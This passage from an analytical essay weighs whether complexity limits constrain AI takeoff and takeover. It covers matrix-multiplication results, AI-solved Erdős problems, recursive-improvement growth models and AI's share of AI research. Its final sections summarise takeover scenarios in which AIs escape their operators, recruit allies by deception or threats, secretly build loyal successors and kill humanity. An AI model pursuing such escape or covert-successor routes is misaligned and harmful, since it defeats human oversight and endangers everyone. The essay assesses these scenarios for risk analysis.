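where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. Gwern compares the highest rating of the world champion Magnus Carlsen, about 2882, with the 3358 of the program Komodo in 2016. The difference of 476 points gives the program an average score of 0.94. If every game had a winner, it would win a five-game match about 99.8% of the time.

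A small advantage is valuable in chess, a race, an auction or a war because the result depends on how the competitors compare with each other. Gwern gives shipping as another example. Profit margins there are only a few per cent of revenue, so a company that removed the last 1 or 2% of inefficiency from its planning would gain a lot on its rivals. But many rewards don't depend on beating anyone. A driver whose tour is within 0.05% of the shortest can gain almost nothing from a perfect planner, and one traffic jam would cancel the gain.

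Small advantages can also accumulate. An investor who earns 6% a year ends up with about 60% more after fifty years than one who earns 5%. In a project with fifty steps that must all succeed, a worker who gets each step right 98% of the time finishes about 36% of projects, while one who gets each step right 99% of the time finishes about 61%. Small gains in reliability therefore make a large difference in long projects, and they don't require solving any larger instance of a hard problem. The advantage stops growing if rivals copy the better method or nothing is left to gain.

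### Ceilings

Some tasks, such as noughts and crosses, have a limit on performance that no amount of intelligence can raise. Researchers reached that limit in draughts in 2007, when they proved that perfect play leads to a draw. Chess has a limit too, but real players can only get closer to it. Hutter thinks the universe may contain enough matter to build a perfect chess player, but probably not a perfect Go player.

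He then asks whether the real world has a ceiling too. He and a colleague defined a measure of intelligence between 0 and 1 that averages an agent's performance over all possible environments, giving more weight to simple ones. AIXI, his theoretical agent with infinite computing power, has the highest score. Real agents can approach that score but never reach it.

On such a scale, intelligence can't grow without limit. One could replace a score I with 1/(1 − I), which goes to infinity as I approaches 1, but Hutter thinks this would only change the numbers. A chess program that improves from 0.998 to 0.999 is only slightly better, even though its score on the new scale doubles from 500 to 1,000. He adds that a tiny difference might still decide which of two nearly perfect agents survives. A limit on intelligence therefore doesn't limit its consequences to the same degree.

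The limits on prediction are harder to locate. Sotala (2016), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, quotes the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, who argues that uncertainty accumulates as one looks further ahead, until more computing power no longer helps. Lawrence infers a fundamental limit on how intelligently anyone can decide. Sotala accepts that limits exist but sees no reason to think humans are close to them.

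His main evidence comes from a forecasting contest that the psychologist Philip Tetlock helped run. The contest scored forecasts from 0 (perfect) to 2, and answering "50%" to everything scored 0.5. In the first year the best participants, known as superforecasters, scored 0.25 and the others 0.37. Someone would get the same scores by always giving the correct answer a probability of about 65% and 57%, respectively. In the second year the superforecasters scored 0.07, which corresponds to about 81%, although the questions had changed and may have been easier. The superforecasters were also more accurate 300 days ahead than the others were 100 days ahead.

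If each extra month of foresight multiplied the work, looking three times as far ahead should have taken an enormous effort, but some superforecasters spent only a few hours a day on many questions. Sotala notes that people can usually consider only about three causes at once, and he expects an AI to build far larger models of events. That could help, but a model with thousands of causes also needs enough data to show how they interact, and there is little such data in politics.

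The contest mostly asked about events within a year or so. In an earlier study by Tetlock, experts who made long-term political forecasts did no better than untrained newspaper readers. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, whom Sotala cites, consider such forecasting impossible and ask how anyone could have foreseen the twentieth century if Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been born girls. But not all such limits are permanent. Weather forecasting was largely guesswork until meteorologists had a good theory of the atmosphere. Nobody knows which of today's unpredictable subjects still lack a theory and which are inherently chaotic.

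### How far humans are from the ceiling

The distance to the ceiling varies from task to task. In noughts and crosses it is zero for any competent adult. If the Unique Games Conjecture is true, it is also zero for the guaranteed quality of the host's seating plan. In chess, a program was playing 476 rating points above Carlsen in 2016, so he was at least that far below the ceiling. People couldn't have measured this gap while humans were the best players. Computers have since worked out perfect play for every position with at most seven pieces, and in one of them the winning side needs 549 moves to force checkmate.

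For intelligence in general, the evidence is indirect. In Gwern's comparison of brains, a cat has about 11 times as many nerve cells as a mouse but isn't 11 times better at much, and a human has about 113 times as many as a cat. Each extra cell seems to add less than the one before, yet at some point the additions were enough for humans to gain control of the planet. Sotala makes a similar point about chimpanzees, whose brains are about a quarter the size of ours, and infers that limited improvements to a mind can make it drastically more capable.

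The comparison is suggestive, but it doesn't isolate the quality of individual minds. Humans went to the Moon with knowledge that billions of people had accumulated over thousands of years, and a person who grew up alone in a forest could not have done it. Some of the human advantage over chimpanzees therefore comes from being part of a collective. The comparison also shows only that minds could be much better than a chimpanzee's, and we can't infer from it how much better they could be than a human's.

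Hutter sees no good reason why humans should be near the top of the scale. He doubts that we are already "near-optimal goal achievers", but says he can't rule it out. Walsh sees no reason to suppose that human intelligence is close to its limits, and little reason to suppose that the limits are far beyond it. An AI that found something people had looked for and missed would be more direct evidence.

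### Better methods for multiplying matrices

In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. His method, applied twice, multiplies two 4-by-4 matrices with 49 multiplications. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced that its system AlphaEvolve had found a way to do it with 48, for matrices whose entries may be complex numbers. AlphaEvolve uses language models to propose changes to a program. It then runs and scores each new version, and uses the best ones as starting points for further changes.

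Saving one multiplication compounds for large matrices, because one can treat a large matrix as a 4-by-4 matrix of smaller blocks and use the method again inside each block. The table shows the effect for two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns. The last row comes from the lower bound that OpenAI announced in November 2026. According to *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026), multiplying two n-by-n matrices requires at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, however many additions one uses.

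| | Multiplications |
|---|---|
| School method | 68.7 billion |
| Strassen's method, used repeatedly | 13.8 billion |
| AlphaEvolve's method, used repeatedly | 12.2 billion |
| OpenAI's claimed minimum | 67 million |

AlphaEvolve's method doesn't contradict any hardness result. Matrix multiplication was already known to be solvable in polynomial time, and 12.2 billion is far above any proven minimum. The table also shows how loose a lower bound can be at a particular size. OpenAI claims to know the exact exponent, but for these matrices its bound still allows a method about 180 times better than AlphaEvolve's. OpenAI's own method approaches the exponent of 9/4 only as the matrices grow very large, and *New Math from OpenAI* (TheZvi, 2026) reports that nobody has yet found a case where it is faster in practice.

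The lower bound also needs checking. OpenAI argues that faster multiplication would make it possible to check several lists for repeated items with a smaller circuit than a known bound allows. A proof-checking program has verified only a narrower version, in which the method is not allowed to use division, and OpenAI had announced no independent review when it published the proof.

If both this proof and the refutations of the exponential time hypothesis hold, many experts were too pessimistic in expecting 3-SAT to need exponential time, and many were too optimistic in hoping to multiply matrices in barely more than n² steps. So a guess about where a limit lies is weak evidence about what a smarter mind could do, even if most experts share it.

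It is less clear whether AlphaEvolve's result shows quality or only more computation. It came from trying and scoring a large number of programs, which fast hardware and many copies can do. But the search produced a better method, which anyone can now use without repeating the search. Within weeks, three human researchers had published a version that avoids complex numbers. Nobody had found such a method in the previous 56 years, but people could evidently do this kind of work once they knew that 48 was possible.

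### Open problems with a fixed budget

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, left more than a thousand problems of very uneven difficulty. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a test built from 68 of the most interesting, which Thomas Bloom chose from the 652 still unsolved on his website. An AI has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step of a proof. The AI has no internet access but can consult 476,000 mathematics papers.

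Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the first results, from September. Five models each had one attempt at each of the 68 problems, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, for $218 and $247, and the other four models solved none. All five had the same budget, so Astra's advantage doesn't come from a larger one. Epoch AI ran Astra six times on one of the two problems, and it succeeded every time, once for only $47, while other models used up $300 on the same problem and failed.

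More computation helped somewhat. In further attempts, mostly with larger budgets, Astra solved three more problems, raising the total from two to five. Each of these three solutions cost more than $300. Epoch AI spent over $220,000 on all the attempts together, about eleven times the cost of the original test. The other problems remained unsolved after 172 attempts.

A different model then did much better. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) counts 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October, many of them in a collection of proofs that OpenAI had released that month. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that OpenAI produced the collection with an unreleased model, which used on average the equivalent of about three hours of reasoning with its public models for each solution. That suggests the model was better, and didn't just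 search for longer. But the comparison is rough, because only 127 of the 372 solved problems in the collection came with formal proofs, and writing one can be most of the work. An OpenAI model's disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture took 18 pages, while the version in Lean ran to 1.2 million lines. OpenAI also hasn't said which of the roughly 4,000 problems it tried the model couldn't solve. Training the model took computation too, so part of its apparent quality may have come from computation done before the test.

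An older Google DeepMind system, AlphaProof Nexus, shows how much it can matter how a search is organised. *Агент Google DeepMind решил 9 открытых математических задач Эрдёша* (2026) reports that it solved nine of 353 Erdős problems with several agents working in parallel. When the researchers later gave those nine to a much simpler agent that just alternated between writing a proof and checking it, it also solved them all, but at a higher cost on the hardest. Nine is also a generous count, because according to Adamczewski and Bloom the nine statements belong to seven problems, and the system unambiguously settled only four of those.

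No algorithm can settle every mathematical statement, and deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most n pages is NP-complete. Proving theorems is therefore hard in general, but each Erdős problem is a single statement, which may have a proof that a good searcher can find. Astra's two successes and 66 failures are what one would expect from an imperfect heuristic, as are the successes and failures of human mathematicians.

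It is harder to say whether these proofs are beyond what humans can do in practice, as the definition of quality superintelligence requires. Mathematicians had worked on most of the 68 problems for decades without solving them, which is some evidence that the proofs are beyond them. However, Adamczewski and Bloom warn that even a famous problem may fall to a small change in known methods that everyone had overlooked, and that experts may need time to tell a new idea from a rearrangement of old ones. Sometimes all that is missing is a decision to try. TheZvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes an observer who noted that, after OpenAI announced Astra's ten results in August, two models already on the market proved one of them in ordinary chats. Those models may have had the ability for some time, but it also helped that their user already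 knew the problem could be solved.

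## Takeoff arguments sorted by what they need

An AI that finds better methods in mathematics might also find better methods of building AI, and its successor might be better still at finding them. Most arguments for a rapid takeoff (the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it) rely on such a loop, but they differ in what has to improve on each pass. Some require each AI to be smarter than the one that made it. Hardness results should matter much less for the others, which require only that the AIs become faster or more numerous.

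### Each AI designs a smarter one

The mathematician I. J. Good made the best-known argument of the first kind in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) points out that Good leaves implicit the step in which each new machine designs a better one.

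This step is the weak point. A machine that designs better than people can build something better than people could, but it doesn't follow that it can build something better than itself, or that the tenth improvement will be as large as the first. The philosopher David Chalmers later filled this gap by adding the premise that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

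The outcome depends heavily on whether the percentage gains stay constant. If each AI is 10% more intelligent than its maker, the fiftieth is about 117 times as intelligent as the original designer. If each gain is nine tenths as large as the one before (10%, then 9%, then 8.1%), intelligence never exceeds about 2.65 times the starting level, however many generations there are.

Chalmers supports the premise with the example of Turing, whose design ability was a little above average but who designed a computer, while the average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that a single case from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries were still plentiful, can't show that the gains stay proportionate over a long process. He also doubts that intelligence set Turing apart, since some of Turing's contemporaries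 may have been more intelligent but much worse at designing computers.

### When design gets harder faster than designers improve

In an objection to Good's loop that *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes at length, Ramez Naam argues that the difficulty of designing minds may grow faster than the ability to design them. Suppose that designing a mind of intelligence N takes N² units of work. An AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it can do twice as much work, which is enough to design a mind √2 ≈ 1.41 times as intelligent as the team. That is only about 70% of the AI's intelligence, so its successors get less intelligent.

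Gwern replies that this can't be literally right, because the AI could copy itself to produce a successor 100% as intelligent with little effort. The example is also odd because the AI does worse than the team that built it, even though it is a more capable designer and the team had just built something twice as intelligent as itself.

In a second post, Naam uses a more coherent assumption, that a mind of intelligence 1 can create one of intelligence 2, where "intelligence" means the ability to do AI research. Under the square law this takes four units of work, so a mind of intelligence N can do 4N units and create a mind of intelligence 2√N. Naam also considers exponential difficulty, which he thinks is quite likely. The table shows both cases with fixed computing resources and with 1,024 times as much computing for every generation.

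| Work needed for intelligence N | Successive AIs | Ceiling | Ceiling with 1,024 times the computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| N² | 2, 2.83, 3.36, 3.67 … | 4 | 4,096 |
| 2ᴺ | 2, 3, 3.58, 3.84 … | 4 | 16 |

Naam is right that neither series runs away if resources are fixed. But Gwern's other main reply is that an AI could acquire more computers. This reply is very strong if difficulty grows like N², because the ceiling then rises in proportion to computing power, but much weaker if difficulty grows exponentially.

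Gwern also rejects the idea that growth must continue forever to matter. An AI could escape its operators' control before its growth stops. Even at the lowest ceiling in the table, the AI would be four times as good at AI research as the entire team that built the first one.

### Is designing a mind a hard problem?

Naam guesses at how quickly the difficulty grows. In *Computation complexity of AGI design*, the AI theorist Vanessa Kosoy offers a reason for that growth. She treats design as an optimisation problem in which every program has an intelligence score and the designer looks for a high-scoring program of a given length. There are 2ⁿ programs n bits long, and she conjectures that the search takes exponential time. She argues partly that an AGI would be a "magic wand" people could delegate every other problem to, and that mathematics seems to rule out algorithms that are too good to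 be true.

Human brains exist, though, so evolution must have found a solution. Kosoy attributes this to luck. In an infinite universe, even a very improbable event happens somewhere, and in this case observers exist only where it happens. She imagines the human mind as an "easy" module, which natural selection could improve step by step, joined to a "hard" module that appeared by chance. Engineers might copy the hard module from the brain and improve the easy one, but designing a better hard module would be intractable.

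Kosoy offers no proof of the conjecture and describes her own argument as handwaving, so the conjecture is not a hardness result. Even a proof would only describe how the difficulty grows. In reply to a commenter, she agrees that AGI design could have exponential complexity while human-level AI remained feasible with the resources available. Another commenter objects that nobody needs the best or the shortest program, only one that works.

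Kosoy expected that engineers would have to copy the brain, which now looks doubtful because developers have built language models that prove open theorems without copying a brain. Those models learned from a huge amount of human writing, so they may have picked up part of the hard module from it, and going far beyond human ability could still be harder than reaching it. But even if she is entirely right, engineers who had copied a brain could run it faster and make more copies.

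### Ideas that get harder to find

Thorstad's doubts don't depend on complexity theory. He grants for the sake of argument that AI may come close to human intelligence, but doubts that it will then improve at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than we are. He thinks such an extraordinary claim needs equally extraordinary evidence, because rapid growth often ends. In 1960, for example, a model predicted that the world's population would become infinite by 2026.

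Thorstad argues that discoveries get harder to make over time, as in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, adjusted for inflation, and fewer than one in the 2000s. Moore's law, the doubling of hardware capacity about every two years, held from 1971 to 2014 only because the semiconductor industry put in vastly more effort as research productivity fell eighteenfold. Thorstad thinks Bostrom's model of an explosive takeoff gets this history wrong, because it assumes that roughly constant effort produced such doublings.

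Thorstad thinks replacing human researchers with AIs would not stop research productivity from falling, because the difficulty lies in the problem rather than in who works on it. The pattern resembles a hardness result in that respect, but it was observed in other fields, and no theorem determines how quickly ideas about AI will run out. Thorstad allows that falling productivity may not prevent a modest advance beyond present knowledge, but it threatens a process that has to continue through many rounds.

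He also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing behind it, because exponential increases in computing power have brought at best linear gains in chess ratings and weather prediction. Ord points out that a chess rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, on which 400 extra rating points mean ten times the strength. A program whose rating rises linearly is therefore improving exponentially on the more basic measure. Thorstad challenges his opponents to name a measure of performance that grows exponentially, and this seems to be one, although nobody has shown that it is the right measure of the ability to design AI.

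### Faster machines that build faster machines

A rapid takeoff could happen even if AIs never became smarter than their makers. Gwern imagines billions of emulated human minds running on cheap hardware and finds it hard to believe they would change nothing. In 1985, Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of AI research, described a feedback loop that depends only on speed.

Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AIs take over the research that makes this happen. Once the computers are twice as fast, the AIs are too, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. The total time is

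2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

and before the end of the fourth year the AIs' speed passes every finite level. They do the same kind of thinking at the end as at the beginning.

Thorstad is right that Moore's law needed more and more effort, but that alone would barely delay the loop. Effort rose eighteenfold over 43 years, or about 14% per doubling. If AI labour could supply all the effort, each doubling would take 57% as long as the one before, instead of 50%, and the whole series of doublings would take about 4.7 years instead of four.

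A minimum time for each doubling makes much more difference. Suppose no doubling can take less than three months, because making chips and running experiments takes time. The first four doublings take 3.75 years, as before, and leave the AIs 16 times as fast. Every later doubling takes three months, so growth is then ordinary exponential growth. The AIs reach 32 times their original speed after four years and 512 times after five, whereas Moore's law at its usual pace gives less than a sixfold increase in five years. If the speedup came entirely from faster switching, it would take about seven years to use up the five orders of magnitude that Sandberg estimated were left.

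Without a minimum, speed doesn't even have to double with each generation. The roboticist Hans Moravec calculated that it is enough for the second generation of machines to be four times as fast as the first, the third nine times as fast, and so on. The waits of 1, ¼, 1/9, … then add up to only about 1.64 times the first wait. If later generations are only two, three and four times as fast as the first, and so on, the waits are 1, ½, ⅓, … and their sum grows without limit, so the explosion never happens.

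### More work from the same chips

Solomonoff's loop needs a supply of new chips. A more recent group of models needs only better software, including the one in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026) by Tom Davidson and colleagues. Ord derives the basic version from an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for the growth of technology:

growth of A per year = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

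In the AI version, A is efficiency, the amount of AI work that a given amount of computing produces. L is the amount of research labour, and the constant δ sets how productive that labour is. The exponent λ is at most 1 because researchers working at the same time hinder one another and duplicate work. β is greater than 0 because later ideas are harder to find. With a fixed number of human researchers, the percentage growth rate of A falls as A rises.

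Now suppose AIs do all the research. The amount of labour is then computing power times efficiency, L = C × A, and the equation becomes

growth of A per year = δ × C^λ × A^r, where r = 1 + λ − β

Doubling efficiency also doubles the research workforce, which multiplies the percentage growth rate by 2^λ. The remaining ideas are harder, which divides the rate by 2^β. Growth therefore speeds up if λ > β, or equivalently if r > 1. The result is a *labour explosion*, runaway growth in the amount of AI research work, without any single AI having to become smarter.

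The table compares two illustrative cases, one with λ = 0.75 and β = 0.25 (r = 1.5) and the other with λ = 0.5 and β = 1 (r = 0.5). In both cases, computing power stays fixed and efficiency starts out growing at a rate of 100% a year.

| | r = 1.5 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling of efficiency | 7.0 months | 9.9 months |
| Second doubling | 5.0 months | 14.1 months |
| Third doubling | 3.5 months | 19.9 months |
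| Total time for ten doublings | 1.9 years | 62 years |

In the first case, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the last, and the formula gives infinite efficiency after two years. In the second, each doubling takes about 41% longer than the last. If each AI can build on its predecessors' work, Naam's square law also fits this model, with λ = 1 and β = 2. Then r = 0, and A rises by the same amount every year without exploding or reaching a ceiling.

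Ord stresses that the model does not describe growing intelligence. If A rises a thousandfold, the same computers do a thousand times as much research work, but the minds doing it may be no better at it than before. He regards the model as something of a lower bound, since AIs could also use their labour to make their successors smarter. But even unlimited labour might not produce every kind of ability. Much recent progress comes from training on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and Ord suspects that AIs might not improve on tasks where it can't.

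### How short a generation can be

The equation also treats improvement as continuous, so that every tiny gain immediately speeds up the next. In practice, an AI has to find an improvement, and developers have to test it and often train a new model, before the improvement contributes to further research. Ord calls the time for one round of AI improving AI the *generation time* and shows that it determines whether growth can become infinite.

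Suppose A starts at 1 and grows by A² in each generation. In the continuous version, where A grows at a rate of A² per year, it reaches infinity after one year. If each generation lasts a year, A is only 2 after the first year, and then 6, 42, 1,806 and more than three million in the years that follow. A stays finite because only a finite number of generations fit in before any date, and each adds a finite amount. This holds however large the gains are, as long as the generation time never falls below some minimum above zero.

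Ord proves that A becomes infinite in a finite time only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up without limit. Solomonoff's doublings meet both conditions until the three-month minimum applies. Even a constant gain of 1 per generation is sufficient if the generation times shrink quickly enough.

He thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. An AI may take seconds to redesign the software around it, but a better training method takes months, and a successor to the most advanced chip-making technology takes decades. The faster kinds of improvement affect only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so he expects their gains to run out unless the slower parts improve too. He finds it plausible that growth will accelerate while AI takes over from people and the generation time falls, then continue at a steady, much higher exponential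 rate before levelling off.

This reassures us only that progress won't be infinite. Ord points out that if AI just made research ten times faster, society would get a decade's progress every year, which might be dangerous in itself.

### Does a labour explosion escape the lower bounds?

A labour explosion needs no AI smarter than a good human researcher, but complexity theorems can still limit it, because its gains in efficiency come from better methods. If A rises a thousandfold on the same hardware, the AIs do the same thinking in a thousandth of the steps. In the earlier notation, f has fallen, so any lower bound on f limits how far A can rise.

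Language models spend most of their computation multiplying matrices. OpenAI's lower bound, if it holds, limits how little computation each multiplication can take, but developers could still reduce the total by finding a model that does as well with fewer or smaller matrices. Nobody has proved a lower bound on the computation that research requires, and it is hard to see how anyone could without an exact definition of the task.

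The known limits apply to components, and some leave much more room for improvement than others. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) gives the example of a program that uses 50% of a chip's capacity, which can become at most twice as efficient. By contrast, the training needed to match OpenAI's GPT-2 at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Researchers of ordinary human ability achieved most of that reduction, which suggests that a great many AIs of similar ability could continue the work, though it doesn't show how much room is left.

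Cunningham and colleagues also explain how uneven limits could cause a "growth spurt" that soon ends. If two processes each use half the computing and AI can improve only one of them, then by Amdahl's law overall efficiency can at most double. Ord adds that the best possible neural network might be far less efficient than the best possible program of any kind, so an explosion could stop at the limits of neural networks, well below any fundamental limit.

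Kosoy's conjecture is relevant to this loop too, because AI researchers looking for more efficient programs are also searching an enormous space. If the search becomes exponentially harder, no fixed value of β describes it, and progress eventually slows more than the model predicts. But each round of the loop requires finding only the next improvement, not the best program.

Another loop can run without better methods. AI companies can spend their revenue on more chips, run more copies and earn more revenue. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. No theorem about algorithms limits this growth, though shortages of electricity or money could.

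### What AI already contributes to AI research

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its research and development its Claude models do, using a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, meaning that it completed most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. In more than 90% of the work, Claude either led or did large parts of it under close human direction, but none of the work was fully autonomous. About 30,000 agents were active at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

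Research has sped up less than one might expect from these numbers. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 describes the company's research as significantly faster because of AI, but the company doesn't yet believe it is twice as fast. AI has therefore saved less than half the time, even though Claude writes a large majority of the code. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint, which Anthropic recognises as a case of Amdahl's law.

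All these figures are Anthropic's own, and the quality of its evidence has varied. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. The reviewers thought a survey about the use of Anthropic's models provided little evidence, partly because of its sample size and question framing. They also objected that Anthropic had overlooked how much research could accelerate before AI does all of it.

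Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the loop directly, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives AI models an overall score. They calculate that progress would accelerate without more people or chips if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate that the gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, and say it has been rising lately. They call this a rough calculation with vast uncertainty in both the data and the model.

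Taken at face value, the numbers mean that the loop has about 60% of the strength it needs. If it stays at 60%, each gain from outside still leads to a further gain 0.6 times as large, then one 0.36 times as large, and so on, for a total of 2.5 times the original gain. In the long run, growth in computing power and staff would then produce 2.5 times as much algorithmic progress as it would without feedback.

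The largest gap in the evidence is whether extra thinking can replace experiments. In the simple labour model, more AI labour means more research, but researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. If extra thinking can't replace those experiments, a growing AI workforce would increasingly have to wait for chips. Studies of how far labour can substitute for computing power have been inconclusive.

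Better measurements may not settle whether growth becomes explosive, because that depends on how the returns and generation times behave over the whole process. Ord warns that no measurement over a limited period can confirm explosive growth or rule it out. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, likewise finds that an intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect in advance or to rule out. Ord suggests that governments could require AI companies to report their current generation times, especially for training new models.

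## Takeover arguments sorted by what they need

In a *takeover*, AI systems gain control over humanity's future against human wishes. Adams thinks hard problems offer some protection against this, because they limit every AI and so rule out godlike powers of calculation. He complains that people who argue about superhuman machines assume such powers at the start, then debate only whether the machine could deceive people or seize the power grid. He also thinks the idea of a takeover is too vague to justify extreme measures, such as banning whole branches of computing research.

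He proposes that we build such boxes deliberately, as cryptographers do. A billion computers that each tried a trillion keys a second would need about 11 billion years to try every possible 128-bit key. Faster or more numerous computers hardly help the attacker, because making the key 20 bits longer cancels out a millionfold increase in computers. The protection holds only if nobody finds a better method than trying keys. A more basic difficulty is that a completely sealed AI is useless, so people who want its work have to let something out of the box. Adams admits that he has not worked out how to turn cryptography into AI safety.

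Naturally occurring hard problems protect us even less, because they limit us as well as the AI. Aaronson (2017) answered this kind of argument in *P ≟ NP*. P ≠ NP would plausibly limit human brains as much as computers, so we can't infer any difference between them from it. He writes that robots could defeat humanity without being able to solve every problem in NP efficiently. They would only need to be smarter than us, with "imperfect heuristics better than the imperfect heuristics" we got from evolution. Conversely, a proof that P = NP might hasten a robot uprising but wouldn't guarantee one, since an efficient method for NP helps only with work whose results a program can check quickly.

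However, Aaronson doesn't think we can ignore hard problems in practice. He suspects that everyday experience makes them look less serious than they are, because nobody attempts a search they know is hopeless. Takeover stories could mislead us for the opposite reason, because an author can give a fictional AI an ability without noticing that it would require a hopeless search. These stories are therefore worth going through one step at a time.

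### Four questions about each step

1. Have people or organisations done it before?
2. Can many workers share it?
3. Does it have to wait for the physical world?
4. Does it need a hard problem solved, in a case where good heuristics fail?

People have already stolen large sums of money online. In 2016, hackers tried to transfer almost a billion dollars out of the account of Bangladesh's central bank and got away with $81 million. A larger gang could attack many banks at once. The hackers used stolen passwords, so they didn't need to break any encryption, and they had to wait only for banks to process the orders.

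Building an air force also has precedents, but it takes much longer. American factories made about 6,000 aircraft in 1940 and 96,000 in 1944, with the support of the government and most of the public. Faster thinking might have shortened those four years, but the factories would still have needed aluminium and machine tools.

No theorem rules out an AI of human ability doing what people have already done. A step nobody has taken is harder to judge, because it may need a better mind than any human has, or it may need more workers than anyone has ever had.

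A plan can also lack a precedent even when each of its steps has one. People have robbed banks, bribed officials and won wars, but no group has ever taken over the world. The American aircraft industry worked in the open, whereas AIs planning a takeover might have to hide what they were building.

### Four scenarios

Holden Karnofsky makes the best-known argument from numbers in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes. He assumes that AIs have roughly human abilities and, for whatever reason, coordinate to overthrow humanity. He sets aside the usual argument, in which a superintelligence invents new weapons and manipulates people with superhuman skill. By "defeat" he means that the AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain us all.

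The AIs in Karnofsky's scenario have no bodies, but they can earn money, hack into computers and recruit human allies with promises, deception or threats. The allies rent servers and property, which gives the AIs a base that is safe from shutdown. The AIs then expand until they have enough military equipment, or enough control over everyone else's, to win. Karnofsky compares them to a huge population of skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. He thinks we would be right to worry about those people even though they couldn't set foot on Earth.

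He considers two ways this could start. In the first, companies run enormous numbers of AIs, which he expects because it is profitable, and let them operate robots and perhaps weapons. The AIs would mostly behave well until they saw a chance to act together, as people do before a revolution. In the second, companies deliberately run only a few AIs, but one might escape, rent computers through human allies and multiply. He thinks the second way could be more dangerous in some respects, since the escaped AI would have little competition for computers.

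A population of copied human minds would be an even clearer case, because emulations have human intelligence by definition. *Complexity no Bar to AI* illustrates the advantage of copying with the game of Go. Producing a human champion takes millions of children to choose from and at least 15 years of training, whereas anyone with the program AlphaZero can copy it to another computer. The economist Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes what a society of emulations might look like. He expects most emulations to be copies of a few hundred exceptionally productive people, and the economy to double every month or so. Humans would lose their jobs and live on their investments.

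Hanson thinks the emulations might respect human property because they would rely on the same laws to protect their own, and he doesn't predict a revolt. But humans would depend on the goodwill of a much larger and faster population that no longer needed their labour. Whether that counts as a takeover depends on whether humans agreed to it and could still reverse it.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in 2025, relies much more on smarter minds. In the worse of its two endings, AIs take over AI research and secretly design a successor loyal to them. That successor wins the American government's trust, spends several years building a robot economy, and then kills humanity with biological weapons. The scenario also uses speed and copies. According to its *Compute Forecast*, a leading company at the end of 2027 will be able to run a million superintelligent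 copies at 50 times human speed, using 6% of its computing power. Even if each copy were only as capable as a person, together they would do the work of 50 million people.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares rely most on quality. In the book's central story, an AI called Sable escapes from the company that trained it, obtains money and human helpers, and spreads an engineered disease that leaves the survivors dependent on AI. It later develops technology far beyond ours. They offer the story only as an illustration, because they think a much smarter opponent would find a way to win that no human author could predict.

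But *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, argues that an AI wouldn't need every advantage, since clear superiority on "one or two dimensions" may be enough for a decisive one. It estimates that a mind running on existing chips could think 10,000 times faster than a person. A transistor can switch billions of times a second, while a nerve cell fires at most about a hundred times a second, and the estimate allows a thousand switches in a row to imitate each firing. That calculation covers only the signals between cells, and real chips also lose time fetching data from memory.

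The table applies the four questions to the main steps of each scenario.

| | Done before? | Can copies share it? | Waits for the physical world? | Needs a hard problem solved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's human-level AIs | Each step, yes | Mostly | Yes, for factories and weapons | No |
| Copied human minds | Yes, ordinary jobs | Yes | Yes, for computers and factories | No |
| *AI 2027* | Partly, but nobody has built AIs that much smarter | Partly, as each generation builds on the last | Yes, for years of factory building | Perhaps, for designing the successors |
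| Yudkowsky and Soares | Only the early steps | Partly | Yes, though new technology might shorten the wait | Perhaps, for the new technology |

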